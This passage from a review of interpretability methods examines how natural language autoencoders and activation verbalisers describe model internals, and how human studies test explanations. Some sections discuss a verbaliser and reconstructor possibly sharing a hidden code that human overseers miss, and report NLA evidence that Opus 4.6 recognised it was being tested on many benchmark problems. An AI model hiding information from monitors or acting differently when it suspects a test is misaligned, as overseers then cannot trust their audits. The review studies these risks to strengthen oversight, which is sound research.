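However, the verbaliser and reconstructor might have developed a hidden code, in which word order or odd phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but compression also removes ordinary information.

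Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a high score alone can never rule out such a code. Suppose every description swapped the words "rain" and "drought", and the reconstructor swapped them back before using it. The reconstructions and their score would be the same, but a person would read that the umbrella sentence is about drought. The proof covers any one-to-one rewriting of the descriptions. Denamganaï also looked for private conventions in two released NLAs by giving each one's descriptions to the other's reconstructor. The results showed no sign of a private convention in the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B but some sign of one in the NLA for Gemma 3 12B.

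Even when a description uses no code, it can identify an activation without describing it accurately. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description with two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the vector. If so, the reconstructor would do just as well if the second claim were removed, or replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

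A false claim can improve the score. Suppose a vector is (3, 0), where the first coordinate represents Korean history and the second a particular king. The description "Korean historical records" might lead the reconstructor to estimate (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding the false claim that the text mentions the king might move the estimate to (2.7, 0.4), because the king's name also suggests Korean history. The error falls to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so training would reward the false claim.

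Real NLAs confabulate, meaning that their verbalisers' descriptions contain specific false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had another model check each claim it made about them. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text did not mention. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

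The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness rather than truth. The pattern alone doesn't establish that, since a nearly right claim often contains some truth. The trends were also noisy, and the test covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

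The results over the course of training weaken the argument more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose, though it should have fallen if better reconstruction led to truer descriptions. They find this somewhat reassuring, because it makes it less likely that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation, but they acknowledge that the deletion results gave reason to expect a decline.

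Later experiments also suggest that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good descriptions. Denamganaï reports that Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. The descriptions became more informative on every test during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written.

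Denamganaï's main experiment measured the difference between identifying and describing. For about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of the conversation, then made eight false versions by changing one or two claims. Judges had to rank the true account above the false ones. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a judge with mismatched evidence:

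gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.60, for example, a score of 0.65 would be a gain of 12.5%. A language model judge that read the NLA's descriptions gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation. When the false accounts came from other conversations, judges using the Qwen NLA gained 58% to 74%. Judges could use the descriptions to find the right conversation, but could rarely use them to reject a false detail.

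The argument therefore fails at the step from identification to truth. Good reconstruction is evidence that a description has the right general subject, but it is weak evidence for any particular claim in the description, and even weaker for a claim about motives, which nobody can check against the text.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A description can also be true without revealing anything new. Privileged information is information in a network's internals that can't be obtained from its input and output alone. Li and colleagues tested whether earlier verbalisers provide any. They asked factual questions, such as what currency is used in a country named in the prompt, and compared the verbalisers' answers with those of the same model given only the text of the prompt and the question. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

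| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activation vectors | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbaliser beat the model that never saw an activation vector. A benchmark like this cannot show whether a verbaliser conveys privileged information, because a model can do well on it without any.

The verbalisers might have recovered the prompt from the vectors and then answered from general knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activation vectors. They then gave the reconstructed prompts to an ordinary language model that had no access to the vectors. This model was right 82% of the time on currencies, compared with 79% for LatentQA, and 76% of the time on athletes' sports, compared with 84%. Recovering the prompt is therefore enough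 to explain most of LatentQA's success on this benchmark.

A fairer test needs facts that only the target model knows. The researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a target model on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but both verbalisers scored zero on all six kinds of question. In another version, the researchers shuffled real facts so that a person's name no longer suggested the right country or food. The verbalisers' answers then matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned.

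Li and colleagues also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but LatentQA gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these answers were probably correct by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the answers were invented words that the target had never been trained on, so they can only have come from the verbaliser.

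This is strong evidence against taking a verbaliser's factual answers at face value, although it comes from models with 8 billion parameters and does not cover NLAs. The secret-word task that Torrielli and colleagues used gives a more favourable result. Each target model has learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without ever naming it. The oracle receives the target's activation vectors but none of its text. Without the vectors, its input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. Four oracles named the word in 22% to 43% of cases.

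This information was not in the prompt, so the oracles must have extracted it from the vectors. It may not be strictly privileged, because a person who read enough of the target's hints might also guess the word.

NLAs can also bring out information that a model has but does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and a writer's native language. With nearly every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activation vectors than when given the text. The stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the information. An NLA may therefore help a model report what it has inferred without revealing anything that a stronger model would miss in the text.

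Facts about the model's own processing would be more valuable, but the evidence that descriptions can report them is discouraging. Denamganaï tested whether the NLA's descriptions show that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, using reruns without the hint to establish whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activation vector, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing saw no improvement on a similar task after early training and suspect that the vectors contain little such information. The probe result suggests that, in Denamganaï's models at least, the vectors did contain it and the verbaliser left it out.

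### How sure is the oracle?

A verbaliser produces false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers need a confidence score for each answer. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers scored 80% are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five methods of getting a score on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The table gives the range of each method's results across four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC here measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

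| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the reply "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Choice among the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

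The oracle's stated confidence was useless. In one case it was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer for the word "blue", while confidence based on agreement among samples was 75% and 10%, respectively. Repeated sampling is therefore a better check when the possible answers are unknown, as they usually are in an audit.

The last row also shows the stage at which some errors occurred. Most wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words, but something like "secret" or "password". When the researchers made the oracle choose from the list for those samples, it picked the right word in a third to a half of cases. In those cases, the oracle had extracted the information but failed to display it. When it still chose wrongly, the vector may have lacked the information, or the oracle may have been unable to extract it.

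### Fewer inventions, vaguer descriptions

Another way to find the source of an error is to separate the stages again. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train one model, the inverter, to reconstruct the original text from an activation vector without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. If an answer is wrong, the researcher can check whether the reconstruction contained the necessary information.

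After training the inverter in the ordinary way, the researchers sample eight reconstructions of each text and score how well each one preserves the general meaning, the details, and the names and numbers. They then train the inverter further to favor high-scoring reconstructions over low-scoring ones. On vectors from Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average question-answering score from 0.46 to 0.61. The best earlier method scored 0.49.

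The effect on fabrication was clearest on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, a type of text that the inverter had not trained on.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| Inverter before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| Inverter after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
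| Guessing without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The inverter invented far fewer names, but it hardly ever recovered the right one. It usually left the name out, which is a safer failure than inventing one. The rate of invented names was already low before preference training, so the improvement probably came from separating the stages and not from the new rewards. Preference training made the inverter much worse at recovering the patient's age and sex, and made its reconstructions more repetitive. The method is also limited because an inverter trained to recover the input text can show what a vector preserves from that text, but isn't trained to report what the model has added.

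Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded NLAs for accuracy. A judge model scored each description from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and several likely continuations. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, mainly because the descriptions became vague. For an announcement that mentioned Cornell gift cards and a Korean language programme, a standard NLA's description included made-up connections to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The description from the NLA trained with the accuracy reward mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university.

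Using the reward only for a short final phase worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer, though the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the vectors. The judge gave no credit for claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The reward may therefore make claims about the text more accurate without making claims about motives any more reliable.

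### Themes, repetition and outside checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is accurate. They recommend reading NLA descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, checking factual claims against the original text, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. In their test on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true.

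Recurrence is a useful filter, but the repeated descriptions come from the same verbaliser and may share its biases. Comparing recurring claims with claims that should not appear strengthens the evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The language of the eventual reply appeared repeatedly in the NLA's descriptions long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly ever appeared. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

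They also argue that an NLA has an advantage over a verbaliser that answers questions. Asking such a verbaliser whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, whereas an NLA can mention Russian without being asked. This is a good reason to use NLAs to find hypotheses, but an unprompted claim can still be false, and the warm start also supplies cues about what a description should contain.

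If a theme is missing from an NLA's descriptions, that is also only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it, because the theme may be present at a layer or token that nobody examined. An NLA describes one layer at one token, and Bazzani and Mossing found that some secret words were easier to recover from earlier layers than the one their NLA was trained on. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

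Anthropic advises confirming findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld object that such methods are least available where auditors most need them, for example when a model hides a motive or suspects a test. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registers artificial wording could behave the same way.

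Šekrst and Geld are right that these results do not establish what the model believes, but interventions can still rule out some descriptions. They suggest a check, based on the rabbit experiment, that takes fairly little work. A researcher changes one claim in a description, reconstructs a vector from each version and compares the two. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score gives that claim no support, and it remains a hypothesis. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. If the claim is that the model suspects a test, the prediction should be about how the model would act without that suspicion, because a change in how often it writes the word "test" would show very little.

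## Whether people understand more afterwards

People can read an accurate description of a network and learn nothing from it. Asking them whether they understand is a poor check, because participants in the study by Colin and colleagues felt most confident about the vision model whose features they were worst at locating. Understanding is better defined by what people can do afterwards, such as predicting how the network will behave, finding and repairing its errors, or doing their own work better.

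### Measuring the improvement

Barez and colleagues propose a simple measure of how much an explanation helps people predict a model:

utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Suppose a language model decides whether a message calls for an umbrella, and two groups of people predict its decisions on new messages. The first group gets no explanation and predicts 26 of 40 decisions correctly. The second group is told that the most important feature is labeled "rain" and gets 30 of 40 right. The explanation's utility is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the label may not have helped. With 400 predictions in each group and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 0.03 and the improvement would be fairly convincing.

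If the model is right about 90% of the test messages, people can score 90% at predicting its decisions by working out the correct answers themselves, without learning anything about the model. If the test includes equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, this strategy scores only 50%. The test messages must also differ from the ones people saw explained, since an explanation of a decision often reveals the decision.

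Counting repaired errors instead of correct predictions gives a second measure, debugging utility. Barez and colleagues also suggest checking whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, κ is 0.6. They can still agree on a wrong answer, for example if both think that a feature for branches represents birds.

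Some earlier experiments fit these definitions. Photographs had a utility of about 0.42 in the first image-prediction test by Borowski and colleagues, though that test used only the most extreme activations. Natural language autoencoders raised the success rate of audits by at least 9 percentage points, but the auditor was an AI agent, so the result does not show that a person would benefit.

### Plausible and faithful accounts

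Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used, which could be worse than having no explanation.

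Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts answers with highlighted words and reverses answers with highlighted punctuation would get all 100 right, even though the highlighting does not show which words the model relied on.

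Predicting the model's answers to new questions is a harder test for such a system, because knowing that the model relied on random words would not help. Passing this test still does not prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that evaluations of this kind assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because two programs can sort every list identically by different methods. A person might predict the umbrella model well by assuming that it answers yes whenever a message mentions clouds, even if the model actually uses something that tends to accompany clouds. Unusual messages and interventions on the activations could expose the difference.

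An explanation that simplifies a model will fail on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, existing tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

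### How often researchers test people

Few papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on people.

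The true share of papers that evaluate a method with users is probably higher than Suh and colleagues found. Their search would have missed a paper whose abstract said "we asked thirty doctors", and it excluded workshop papers. They cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that found one in five evaluated a method with users. They argue that even if their own count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

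Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Both approaches measure how plausible an explanation seems. Cost is part of the reason for the shortage. Barez and colleagues add that expertise complicates the results, because an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to a doctor.

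### Prediction studies and their null results

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) is one of the more careful prediction studies. Its 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year.

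In one of the two tests, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In the other test, they saw an input and the model's output, with or without an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. This design avoids both problems with test messages described above, because the researchers balanced right and wrong predictions and kept the explained examples separate from the test items.

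They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple weighted formula to the model's behaviour around one input, and Anchor finds a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The prototype method shows a similar known case, the decision-boundary method shows which edits would change the output, and the composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two result columns and the last two split the same responses in different ways.

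| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

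Two of the twenty results are statistically significant (LIME on income and the prototype method on edited inputs), and chance alone would produce about one. The intervals are wide, so the other results do not rule out a useful benefit. For example, the composite explanation of film reviews could have had any effect from lowering accuracy by 7 points to raising it by 15. Participants rated the composite among the best explanations, but in general their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them with edited inputs.

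Most of these methods explain a model by varying its inputs and observing its outputs, so the study is only indirect evidence about displays of internal representations. It does show that an explanation that looks sensible can fail to help people with some technical training.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports more positive results for explanations that language models write about their own answers. A model might answer "Do all birds fly?" and explain its answer. The participant then predicts the model's answer to a variant such as "Do some birds fly?", first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations made participants' predictions more accurate, although earlier research had found that such explanations can be unfaithful. An explanation may help simply by revealing which facts the model assumes.

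Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges in place of people. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 0.315 and the stronger judge's by 0.156. Step-by-step reasoning did about as well, with gains of 0.302 and 0.149. The stronger judge had less to gain because it already predicted the answers better, so an explanation's utility depends on its reader. The judges could decline to predict, so part of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to guess. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by requiring a prediction every time.

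Language models are much cheaper than human participants, but they can predict a classifier's answers well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) gave a language model a description of a classification task and the class names, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. The model's answers still matched the classifier's well enough to score above 0.7 on several datasets. It could do this by solving the task itself. One remedy is to replace the class names with meaningless ones, so that the model has to rely on the explanation for information about the classes.

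The wording of an explanation seems to matter less than its content. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model judge predicted another model's answers to changed questions. Plain templates that quoted the most influential sentence helped the judge considerably more than fluent rewritten explanations. People might respond differently, but the result is another reason not to treat fluency as a sign of quality.

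### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted people to learn chess from a model, AlphaZero, whereas in most prediction studies people learn about a model. AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level without training on human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

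The researchers looked for directions that distinguish the continuation AlphaZero chooses from one it rejects. Let z⁺(t) be the network's activation vector after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻(t) the vector after t moves of the rejected one. The concept direction v solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. The inequalities require the chosen continuation to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. The researchers reversed the inequalities for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also added rejected continuations that branch off a few moves later, to make an accidental solution less likely.

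As written, the formula also allows v = 0, so an example needs a minimum margin. Suppose the differences z⁺ − z⁻ at two steps are (2, −1) and (1, 0.5), and v must score at least 1 on both. The solution is v = (1, 0), which scores 2 and 1. The second coordinate gets no weight because the first is enough to tell the continuations apart.

Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by starting from positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activation vectors for AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions. This suggested that the layer might contain ideas that human games lack.

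The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each one, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's chosen continuation satisfied the inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

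A second filter measured novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic directions from human games and another from AlphaZero's games, then tried to reconstruct v from the first k directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The score is only a rough measure of what people know, because grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

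### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

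| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from 25% to 47% correct. (The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, but the counts imply 9 points.) Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

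In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work, though the detour looks like a waste of time. Without that weakness, White would be lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

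Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what these two puzzles have in common. If the player did learn a concept, nobody could say what it was. That gives some support to the argument for new words, but it also makes it hard to check what he learned.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, the reported average and the eight rises, three ties and two falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. At that minimum, the average would still be more than two standard errors above zero. A simpler calculation uses only the direction of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes that weren't ties would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof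 of concept and call for a larger one.

The final puzzles were new, so the players did not simply memorise positions. But they may have learned something more general than the concepts, for example that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves and surprising sacrifices. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that elite players already look for unobvious ideas. The reply is reasonable, but these players had missed three quarters of the first puzzles, so they could have improved considerably just by adjusting to AlphaZero's style.

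The student network had a control that the players lacked. The researchers could have shown some grandmasters equally difficult AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts and tested them on the same final puzzles. Because each player studied different concepts, they could also have tested each one on concepts that only the others had studied. If players had improved just as much on those, the training would probably have taught AlphaZero's general style. Improvement only on the concepts they had studied would have been good evidence that the directions correspond to something people can learn.

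### Networks as microscopes

If people can learn chess ideas from a network's internals, they might learn about diseases or materials in the same way. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) calls this microscope AI. Researchers would train a network to predict data, inspect what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, compares this with using Google Translate, which gives an ordinary user only translations, whereas a microscope would give access to all the knowledge about language that the system has picked up.

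Microscopes were attractive partly because they seemed safer, since the network would not take actions in the world. Olah thought they would probably be less competitive than AI agents, which act for themselves, and put more hope in other uses of interpretability. He also expected networks' concepts to become clearer as their abilities approached the human level and more alien beyond it. He hoped people could still learn the alien concepts with enough effort.

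*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of alien concepts in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy in deeper layers was only 50–65%. The deeper layers may represent the game in ways that people do not, or they may contain the human concepts in a form that the method could not read, as happened with the colours of Othello discs.

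In a review posted below Hubinger's article, Daniel Filan found the idea intriguing but was not convinced. Go players had learned a great deal from watching strong programs play and seeing their estimates of who was winning. Filan knew of nothing new about go that people had learned from the programs' internals, though he was unsure whether anyone had tried hard enough. He added that nobody knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame. Looking for it would be a good test for a microscope, since mathematicians already know the theory.

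The AlphaZero study partly answers Filan, because the researchers used internal representations to decide what to teach. But the grandmasters saw only positions and continuations, which a player could also get by using AlphaZero in the ordinary way. To show that the internal representations helped, the study would need a comparison with puzzles chosen without using them, for example from positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The student network learned better from concept positions than from random ones, which is encouraging, but random positions are a weaker baseline.

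A further difficulty in scientific uses is that the network itself may have learned something false. In chess, AlphaZero's results are strong evidence that its ideas work. A network trained on medical data, however, may have learned a quirk of one hospital's equipment, and even a faithful description of that network would then mislead doctors. Interventions on activations cannot detect this, because they show only what the network uses.

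The neurologist in the study by Nauta and colleagues could not tell two groups of comatose patients apart. To check the grouping scientifically, researchers would first need to find the same two groups in patients from other hospitals. They would then need to show that the groups differ in some way that the network did not define, such as the cause of the brain damage or the response to treatment. If doctors already knew the pattern, finding it would support the extraction method but add nothing to medicine. It would also be worth running an ordinary statistical analysis on the same measurements. If that analysis found the two groups just as easily, the discovery would be real, but the network would have contributed little to it.
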